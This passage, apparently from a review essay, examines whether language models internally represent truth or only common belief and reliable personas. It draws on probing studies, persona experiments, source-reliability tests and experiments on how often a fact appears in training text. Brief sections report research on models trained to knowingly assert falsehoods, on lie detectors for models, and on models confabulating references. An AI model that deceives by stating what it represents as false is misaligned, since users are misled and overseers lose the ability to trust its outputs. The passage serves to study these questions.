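The separation between true and false statements is less consistent than these results suggest. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true plain statements about cities lie on the opposite side from true negated ones. Further on, the directions that separate true from false in the two sets are at right angles, and they align only in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association, as between Beijing and China, and that later layers compute something more abstract that takes "not" into account. They could not explain why the difference-in-means probe trained on plain and negated city statements performed poorly in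 the largest model.

The results on negated statements are good evidence that a truth direction doesn't only measure how probable a string of words is. They are much weaker evidence against the view that it measures what people commonly believe. A model could pass the test by representing the common belief that Paris is in France and reversing the result when a statement contains "not".

### Changing the state

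To find out whether the models use the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark moved states along it, using prompts that contained two labelled translations and then a new one for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. They added θ to the states at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. Their measure is the difference between the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE, which they call PD. For false statements, the effect of the change is

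(PD after the change − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements).

A value of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and a value of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. Suppose PD is normally −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones. If adding θ raises PD for false statements from −0.8 to +0.56, the effect is 1.36 / 1.6, or 0.85.

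| Training data and type of probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated; difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated; logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller"; difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text; difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

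A direction found with statements about cities thus changed how the models labelled Spanish translations. Logistic regression classified the translations about as well as the difference in means did, but moving states along its direction had much less effect on the 13-billion-parameter model. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses what the probe has found.

The last row of the table weakens the result, because a direction trained on likely and unlikely text, with no reference to truth, also had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark could only partly explain why. They ran the interventions on plain translations, where truth and probability correlate at +0.95, so pushing a state towards "probable" may have much the same effect as pushing it towards "true". The experiment shows that the models use something that lies along these directions, but it would be stronger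 evidence about truth if the statements to be labelled had been negated.

### Where probes break down

Before this experiment, Levinstein and Herrmann had tested two earlier methods on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and both failed on statements containing "not". One method, from Azaria and Mitchell, trains a small neural network on labelled statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on subjects like animals, cities and inventions, and tested them on scientific facts.

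| Test | Accuracy, depending on the layer |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts, after further training on the plain versions of the facts and on negated statements about companies | 53–60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so an accuracy of 37% is well below chance. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlates positively with truth in plain sentences and negatively in negated ones, as close association would.

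The other method, from Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It takes pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains a probe p to keep

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

as small as possible. The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second is small when at least one score is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Unfortunately, a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it has a penalty of exactly zero and no information about truth. In two of the three layers tested, the probes in effect did this, although the method includes a step meant to hide the grammatical form. Their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

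Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that such failures came from the models rather than the probes. They trained four types of probe on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations, using eight Llama models of increasing capability. With the weakest, Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six subjects. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of that model trained to follow instructions. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Language models thus seem to acquire a consistent truth direction as they become more capable.

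In this test, Bao and colleagues scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. They counted any score above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could succeed and still make many mistakes.

To check that the probes had not just learned the task from their own training examples, they also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and retrained the probes. AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. Pretraining must therefore produce the separation, either because models learn facts or because, as the persona view holds, they learn who tends to state them.

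More recent tests show that a probe's results depend heavily on the layer it reads and the type of statement it is tested on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they ranked almost all negated statements the wrong way round, with an AUROC close to 0. They handled both kinds only in the middle layers. A researcher who had looked only at layer 7 would have concluded that the model has no general representation of truth. Probing too early a layer cannot fully explain the probe failures that Levinstein and Herrmann reported, because they used states from the last few layers of an older model.

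Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder. One task uses sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, little better than chance, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model's activations still contained the information, but along a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with one operation did much worse on two operations and worse still on three. Longer lists and sums also make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause of these drops.

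The best truth direction also depended on the wording around a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. Some probes generalized better with the question, as those trained on arithmetic worked better on facts about cities. But because the direction changes with the wording, it is not a fixed label that the model attaches to a fact regardless of context.

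### True, false and unknown

All the probes so far sort statements into true and false, but models are also given claims they have learned nothing about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested 16 openly available models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. It also included statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model can have learned to be true or false.

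Probes like Marks and Tegmark's often classified these statements confidently as true or false, even when an added procedure let them abstain. They also transferred poorly from one subject to another, and in some settings did worse than asking the model directly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the directions such probes find only partly reflect truth. They built a probe that has separate directions for true, false and neither, and that uses every token of the statement instead of only the last. It was more accurate and transferred better. Shifting the models' internal states along its "true" direction also changed their output more, by 0.44 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.16 for the difference in means.

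The directions for true and false in this probe are not opposites, so a statement can score low on truth without scoring high on falsehood. Hardly anyone writes that Dharān is in Ecuador, and nobody has written that Staakess is in Marbate. If models represented only how often a claim occurs, they should represent these two statements similarly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a distinct signal for statements of the second kind, which suggests that models distinguish claims contradicted by what they learned in training from claims never mentioned there. But the unfamiliar names alone could produce such a signal, so this evidence is only suggestive.

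The criticisms from 2026 are based on small models. The largest that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested has about 14 billion parameters, and the largest that Poulis and colleagues tested has about 9 billion. Marks and Tegmark and Bao and colleagues both found that truth directions become more general in larger or more capable models, so some of the failures may disappear with scale. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on models of up to a trillion parameters and concluded that current methods cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

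### True or commonly believed

Even a probe that handled negation, counting and unknown names might be detecting something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because their statements are simple and uncontroversial, they "cannot disambiguate truth from closely related features" such as being commonly believed or verifiable. They claim to have separated truth from what is likely to appear in training data, and the negated statements support this claim. But they do not try to separate truth from what most people or educated people believe.

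The difficulty is easy to see if one compares what each candidate property would predict:

| Property that the probe might detect | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in France" | "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable wording | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commonly believed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accepted by experts | Yes | No | No |
| True | Yes | No | No |

The plain statement about Paris separates none of these properties. The negated one separates probable wording from the other three, which was Marks and Tegmark's advance. Separating common belief from truth requires a popular misconception, and they deliberately left such statements out. They wanted to know whether models have a unified representation of truth, and trick questions would have confused this with whether the model knows the answer. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the cases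 that matter most for deciding whether models represent truth or consensus.

Adding a few misconceptions to the training data would not fully solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe learns to predict the labels, and researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of. These are nearly always statements that experts accept, so properties such as "accepted by the scientific community" or "true or asserted in textbooks" fit the labels just as well as truth does. Coherence doesn't do much to distinguish truth from these properties either, because people's beliefs about the locations of cities are about as consistent as the facts.

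If a widely believed falsehood is labelled true, a probe for common belief would do better on it than a probe for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed a possible case in Azaria and Mitchell's collection of scientific facts, which includes the statement that humans have five senses. This is widely believed but not clearly true. One of the less tidy collections that Marks and Tegmark used contains claims that people had labelled by hand. They kept only the claims on which the labellers agreed, so a high score on that collection measures agreement with a small group of people.

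*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) directly compares truth with belief, using claims that people in a past era believed and that are now known to be false. The researchers trained one probe to separate true statements from false ones, and another to separate claims that people of the era believed from claims that were false for that era. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles. The truth probe therefore does not detect whether a claim was once believed, or at least not along the same direction.

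This weakly supports the view that models represent truth. The researchers warn that their truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Right angles between probes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Poulis and colleagues found nearly the same angle between two probes that both separated true from false statements about cities, one with a question before the statement and one without. Past beliefs are an easy case because modern text often mentions them as examples of error, so a model that followed present-day consensus would also mark them as false. The arthritis claim is harder because many people still believe and repeat it.

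## The view that models represent speakers, and truth only through them

Documents in the training data contradict each other far more often than they contradict themselves. A forum post may say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and a medical reference work may deny it, but few documents say both. A model that infers what kind of writer produced the text so far can therefore predict the rest better than one that averages over all writers. On the persona view, a model's apparent sense of truth comes from this inference about the writer.

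### Inferring who is writing

The general idea comes from Andreas (2022), who argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model infers some of the beliefs and aims of the context's writer when it predicts the next word, and that these inferences affect what it writes next. In one example, a version of GPT-3 received a passage about Pat, a physicist who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. The model wrote that Pat predicts they will fall at the same rate. When the prompt said instead that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect.

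A toy experiment shows how such inferences can arise. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles, with no labels for the authors. A probe could still identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

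Nothing in this encyclopedia makes the A-type statements true and the B-type statements false. A probe could learn to detect what A-type authors believe, and anyone who agreed with those authors might mistake it for a truth probe. Andreas concludes that we should not expect a model trained on text by people who disagree to have its own belief about any statement, and that beliefs exist only for the individual authors it models in a given context.

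Real text can produce similar representations. Andreas describes a network trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Although the network had never seen the star ratings, a single number in its internal state indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive. Setting that number by hand changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

Models seem to learn to represent a speaker's character early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for four character traits appear in Olmo 3 within the first 0.22% of pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. But a model could represent character in detail without representing who is right about the facts.

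### Grouping reliable writers

Every author is wrong about something, so a model that tracked authors one by one would have no general notion of truth. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models group authors who are right about different subjects but share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call such a group, which might include the BBC and the New York Times, a truthful persona. By "truthful" they mean consistent with what most experts in a field accept, so strictly speaking their hypothesis is about expert consensus.

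If a model infers the persona from the question, its internal state should indicate whether its answer will be truthful before it starts writing. Joshi and colleagues tested this with TruthfulQA on Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. A probe that read only the state at the end of the question did better than guessing, with an F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) of about 65%. Because the state contains no answer yet, Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe detects the question's style or a false assumption in it. The result is modest evidence for personas, since a false assumption makes a false answer more likely whether or not the model represents personas.

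They then trained Alpaca further on truthful or untruthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others. The questions had nothing to do with each other, so the model could not learn the test answers from the training ones. An automatic judge rated 39% of the original model's answers as truthful and 74% after training on truthful ones. Human judges were stricter:

| Further training | Truthful on TruthfulQA | Truthful on a separate set of misconceptions |
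|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia questions | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Training on a fifth of the questions matched the result of training on four fifths, which suggests that the model switched to a way of answering it already had. But only the switch to untruthfulness clearly carried over to the separate set, since the 5-point gain in truthfulness there is well within the margin of error. Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may also come from the model learning to answer "no", which Joshi and colleagues point out is often the right answer there.

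A second set of experiments used invented arithmetic to control who was right about what. Each operator had two readings, such as addition and subtraction, one of which was chosen at random to count as true. Every equation in the training text began with a symbol for its author. In one version, some authors nearly always used the true reading of every operator and others nearly always used the false one. In the other, each author was right about a different selection of operators.

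Joshi and colleagues then tested how the model completed equations when it had never seen the author use the operator. In the version with consistent authors, it gave the true answer for an author who was right about the other operators and the false answer for one who was wrong about them. In the version without a consistent group, its answers followed no clear pattern, and it answered falsely even for the most truthful author. The model had seen true equations for every operator in both versions, so it failed in the second because nothing connected the true answers to each other.

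Probes also found both answers in the model's internal state just before it completed an equation. Whoever the author was, the probes recovered the true answer more than 91% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, compared with less than 48% for answers to an unrelated operation. The model apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the author. If larger models do the same, a model that gives a popular error may also have the correct answer available.

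However, if Joshi and colleagues had swapped the labels "true" and "false" in their arithmetic experiment, the training text would have been the same and the model would have learned the same two groups. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn which group an author belongs to, but it can't show that the model represents which group is right.

### Which sources models learn from

A formal style is one feature that could identify a reliable group. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether models learn more from formal text by writing contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. A newspaper-style text might give Olivia Hamilton one birthplace and employer, and a novel-style text might give others. Each version appeared five times, so a model that relied only on frequency would favor neither. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on these texts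 and measured how often it gave each version of a fact the higher probability.

| Conflict between | Share of facts on which the first won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

These preferences are moderate, but a match in style between the test statements and the training text does not easily explain them, because the models also preferred newspapers when the test statements read like a novel. In the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

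Li and colleagues also investigated where such preferences come from. They attributed biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers, then added neutral texts that agreed with one group more often than with the other. The larger this imbalance was, the more the model favoured that group's claims about *other* people, for whom the evidence was evenly split. The same method reversed the model's preference for newspaper style over novels when nine tenths of the neutral texts agreed with the novels.

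A preference of this kind goes beyond frequency matching, since it favours one answer even when both are equally common. But the model has learned to favour sources that agree with most other text. Where most text is wrong, the same process would favour sources that share its errors.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes something closer to trust in a source. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a Pythia model on "definitions" that linked an alias to a name, together with questions and answers about the aliases. One random string of letters marked definitions that fitted the answers, and another marked definitions that did not. In a second stage, the model saw only new definitions. It absorbed those marked as reliable more than those marked as unreliable,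 though nothing in the second stage showed which were correct. The effect was small but significant, and it was stronger in larger models.

In a variation, the marks were only mostly reliable. When the correlation between mark and reliability was strong enough, the model relied on a definition with the reliable mark even if the questions and answers about that alias contradicted it. Text from a source that is usually reliable can therefore outweigh other text. But when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly what an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a mark it had never seen before than on those with the reliable mark, a result the researchers could not explain.

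Models also learn from sources they can identify as untrustworthy. In experiments from *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained a model on documents that presented false facts but carried an explicit warning that they were synthetic and false. When asked, the model could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy. The training still made it more likely to treat the claims as true, and the warnings clearly weakened this effect only for egregious falsehoods. The persona view does not easily explain this, because a model that learned facts through its estimate of the source should have discounted all of these documents. However, when the researchers explicitly trained the model to pretend that the documents were true, the claims no longer affected its ordinary answers, which fits the view better.

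Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models prompts containing contradictory tables about fictional people, places and products. Eleven preferred tables from both government agencies and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users. But when one social media user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's. When two users shared a single table, the models still preferred the government's. Repeating the text changed the models' preference, even though a second copy from the same user adds no evidence.

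Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found even less sensitivity to sources in 13 models, including GPT-5. They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a named news outlet gave a different number, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. The size of the shift had a correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models were no better. When prompted to rate the outlet first, the models gave ratings that agreed moderately well with established ones (a correlation of 0.41), but the correlation between reliability and shift size rose only to 0.09.

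Schuster and colleagues may have found stronger preferences because their models had no prior information about the fictional facts and had to choose between two sources, whereas the models Ashkinaze and colleagues tested already had an answer. Neither study tests the persona view directly, because a report of what a newspaper says is different from text written by the newspaper. Both studies show that a model can represent how reliable a source is but make little use of that information.

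### What a model gains by tracking truth

Joshi and colleagues' explanation requires truthful authors to share some feature. Ravfogel and colleagues show that the truth of the statements can be enough without one. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model that detects a false statement can better predict the next statement.

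To check the hypothesis on real text, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.09% of the events were false. If false events were scattered at random, the probability that two events from the same article were both false would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual figure was about twice as high, at 0.0009. This support is weaker than it appears, because such labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. For example, an article that correctly reports that a strike did not happen contains a "false" event but no false assertion.

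The gain from tracking truth can be calculated in their simplified world, where both statements in an example are correct with probability ρ and otherwise both have random attributes. Suppose that there are N possible attributes, that N is very large, and that the model has memorized the correct ones. A model that tracks whether the first statement was correct knows which case it is in. If the statements are correct, it predicts the second attribute with certainty and has a penalty of zero. If they are random, it can only spread its probability evenly, for a penalty of log N. Its average penalty is

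(1 − ρ) log N.

A model that does not track this has to hedge. It gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and each of the others (1 − ρ)/N. Its penalty is −log ρ in the correct case and log N − log(1 − ρ) in the random case, which makes an average of

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log N.

The last term is the same for both models. The difference between them is therefore

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

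which is the binary entropy of ρ, in bits. It measures how uncertain the model would otherwise be about which case it is in.

| Share of true examples, ρ | Gain per example |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

The incentive is greatest when true and random examples are equally common, and it almost disappears when nearly all the text is true. But even a small incentive was enough when Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model with ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 training batches, the model had memorized the facts, and it gave the correct attribute almost all the probability even after a false statement. A truth direction appeared abruptly only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after false statements. Truth directions also emerged at ρ = 0.999, but later. At ρ = 1 there was no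 incentive, and this model did not develop a truth direction.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a simplified version of the model, which retrieves the attribute it has memorized for the first subject and combines it with the attribute in the text, with opposite signs. If the two match, they largely cancel out, leaving a shorter vector. The model then rescales this vector to a standard length, which strengthens the signal for the second answer. If they do not match, what remains of them dilutes that signal.

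This order of events matters for the persona view because the model can recognise an unreliable context only by comparing it with facts it has already stored. At least where style gives no clue to the speaker's reliability, the model uses those facts to estimate the speaker, rather than deriving them from that estimate.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real model, Llama 3 8B, using sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. To test whether a truth direction was involved, they moved the internal states at layer 11 towards the true side, along the difference in means between true and false sentences. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. However, the preceding sentences were also about languages, so the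 model may have inferred only that the text is wrong about people's languages. A stronger test of a general truth signal would put false sentences about another subject first.

As Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, "true" in the toy world only means "most frequent", so a truth direction can arise from agreement with the majority alone. If a model were trained the same way on text that mostly repeats a popular error, it would memorize the error, and its truth direction would mark the error as true. It would then treat a document that corrected the error as unreliable and become less confident in its predictions about the rest of that document.

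### Concessions and weak points

Proponents of the persona view agree with Shanahan's 2022 argument that pretraining gives a model no aim of telling the truth, and Andreas goes further by denying that the model as a whole has beliefs. They also agree with Marks and Tegmark that models contain and use a truth direction, but they think it represents something like "what reliable writers say" rather than truth.

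Role play offers some support for this reading. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers replayed a conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. A model's internal representation of which answers are factual reversed for questions related to the conversation, but stayed roughly the same for general ones. One would expect this if the model represented the beliefs of a particular speaker, who may be wrong about chakras and right about geography.

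Dishonest speakers are harder to explain without a separate representation of truth. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models to assert false facts. All the models did so on new questions, but differed in how strongly they still represented the true fact. Those that represented it most strongly also behaved worst in other ways. A natural explanation is that training a model to say what it represents as false pushes it towards the persona of a liar. To distinguish a liar from someone sincerely mistaken, a model has to represent the fact separately from what the current speaker says. That representation might still be of what other, more reliable speakers say, so the result counts against only the strictest version of the view.

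The view is also difficult to refute. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a persona is broad enough to cover other explanations, such as the model learning from the labels on fact-checking websites. If any feature that correlates with truth can count as part of a persona, no probe result can contradict the view.

One test separates truth from what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. As pretraining went on, the models switched back and forth between following the truth and following what sounds true. Both patterns fit the examples, and more training did not settle which one a model would use.

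The view is weakest where no reliable speaker has said anything. Joshi and colleagues accept that, under their hypothesis, a model could not generalize to contexts where it had seen no truthful statements. If a model answered correctly in such a context, its success would need another explanation. Personas also don't explain why a model should prefer the correct answer when correct and incorrect answers are equally frequent and look alike. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) studies this case.

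## Does training favour the true answer or the frequent one?

A model can prefer a true answer only if it has learned that answer, and this depends heavily on how often the training text states it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted how many of a model's training documents mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

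Human annotators, who could see the relevant background text, were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain why models do worse on them. Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the number of relevant documents causes the difference. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, removed every document they had counted as relevant to a sample of questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents.

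One estimate, extrapolated from the effect of model size, is that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Later work confirms that frequency matters but suggests that storage is no longer the main obstacle.

### Rare facts in recent models

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed and fitted the topic. For 16 models of known size, the following formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality:

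quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ again converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. The best fit has α = 1.48 and β = 0.46. A model ten times as large can therefore make up for a topic that is about 1,600 times rarer, since 1.48 / 0.46 is 3.2 and 10^3.2 is about 1,600. The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

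Models that lacked the requested references often gave common material instead. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references in political science, and eight of them were the same famous book with different publication years. Qwen3 8B cited a first author called Smith on all 24 topics.

A wrong answer doesn't mean that a model has never learned the right one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model also correctly answered four questions about it, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

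GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 26–34%. Popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Reasoning before answering raised its recall by 11 points for popular facts and by 20 for rare ones.

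These results do not contradict those of Smith and colleagues. Even a rarely visited Wikipedia page is fairly prominent compared with a topic on which only 32 works exist, and a list of references tests recall without showing what the model has stored. Together, the studies suggest that frequency affects both whether a model learns a fact and how easily the model can recall it later.

### The same fact in different languages

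If a model looked facts up in a single store, the language of the question should make little difference. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, put about 800 questions about countries to 14 models in 13 languages. Several models could say in Arabic that Rashed Al Shashai comes from Saudi Arabia, but not in English, Hindi or Swahili. Errors were generally less common when the question was in the language of the country concerned:

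| Model | Error rate in the country's own language | Error rate in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| Phi-4-14B | 12.9% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6% | 25.8% |

A natural explanation is that Arabic text mentions Saudi artists more often than Swahili text does, and that models transfer only some of what they learn between languages. A simpler explanation is that models guess the country associated with the language of the question, which is the correct answer to every question in the first column. A model that knew nothing about Al Shashai could correctly guess "Saudi Arabia" because the question was in Arabic. The error rates therefore probably overstate how much knowledge is available in only one language. Under either explanation, the probability of a true answer depends on which texts the question resembles.

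### Facts that appear only once

Rare facts cause errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this with birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. Using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, we can estimate that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday isn't in the training text at all. A model that has learned to write like its training text will give dates for these people too, but it has to guess them.

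In their simplified setting, with 364 wrong dates for each person, the error rate of a pretrained model is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, N is the number of examples, and δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies. With s = 0.2 and N = 100 million, the result is about 0.18 − δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would predict the text better. A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict the text badly.

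This explains some of the confabulation that Mácha attributed to models having no way to represent truth. Kalai and colleagues treat errors copied from the training text, such as conspiracy theories, as a separate problem, and note that post-training reduces some of them.

In all of this research, the training text mostly either gives the true answer or doesn't answer the question at all. The true answer becomes more probable as the text repeats it, but repetition might make a false answer more probable by just as much. To find out whether training favours truth as such, researchers have to test models on questions whose true and false answers appear equally often in the training text.

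### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Konstantin Krestnikov tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The main training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov trained small models on this text from scratch, so they had no other source of mathematical knowledge.

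In one version, the errors were random. One solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, while the solution to the next problem contained an unrelated error. In another version, the errors were coherent, meaning that all the false solutions to problems of one type followed the same wrong rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

The usual test for a preference for truth compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution. This is misleading if an error can take several forms. Suppose that half the solutions to a type of problem in the training data are correct and the other half are divided equally among four possible errors. A model that only matches frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.125 to each error. The correct solution is four times as probable as any single error, although the model has no preference for truth. With ten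 equally common errors, it would be ten times as probable.

Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the possible errors together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)),

where the sum runs over every incorrect solution that the program generating the errors could have produced. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 0.5. Frequency matching thus gives a share of 50% however many forms the error can take.

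| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Random errors: share of the correct solution | Coherent errors: share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

With random errors, models of every size appear to strongly prefer the truth on the pairwise test. The corrected measure shows a preference only in the largest of these models, and a modest one, at 59.0%, nine points more than frequency matching would give. A second set of problems, made by a different program, gave 59.4% at the same size.

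The smaller models had not learned the mathematics well and gave some probability to incorrect solutions that never appeared in training, so their very low shares do not show that training favoured errors. Krestnikov also trained models on a related set of problems without any false rule, where the correct solution should have had a share of nearly 100%. Its share was 99.7% in the 86-million-parameter model but only 64.1% in the smallest.

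With coherent errors, there was no preference for truth at any size, and all four figures in the last column are close to 50%. Those figures are for solutions of equal length, because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average and shorter texts tend to be more probable.

Real text gave a similar result. Krestnikov took paragraphs from Wikipedia and replaced names consistently, for example changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text gave the original paragraph the higher probability in only 46–49% of pairs.

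### Errors that a model can predict

Random errors are harder for a model to predict than coherent ones. Krestnikov investigated this with larger models by varying how the errors in the training text were chosen from a fixed set. In one condition, the last digit of one number in the problem determined how much was added to the correct product. In an invented example, a 7 might mean "add 3", so that 27 × 14 became 381 instead of 378. A model can learn such a rule and then predict which error will appear.

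The results for a model with 474 million parameters were:

| How the training text chose the error | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation from all the numbers, which the model did not learn | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| One coherent rule | 49.9% |

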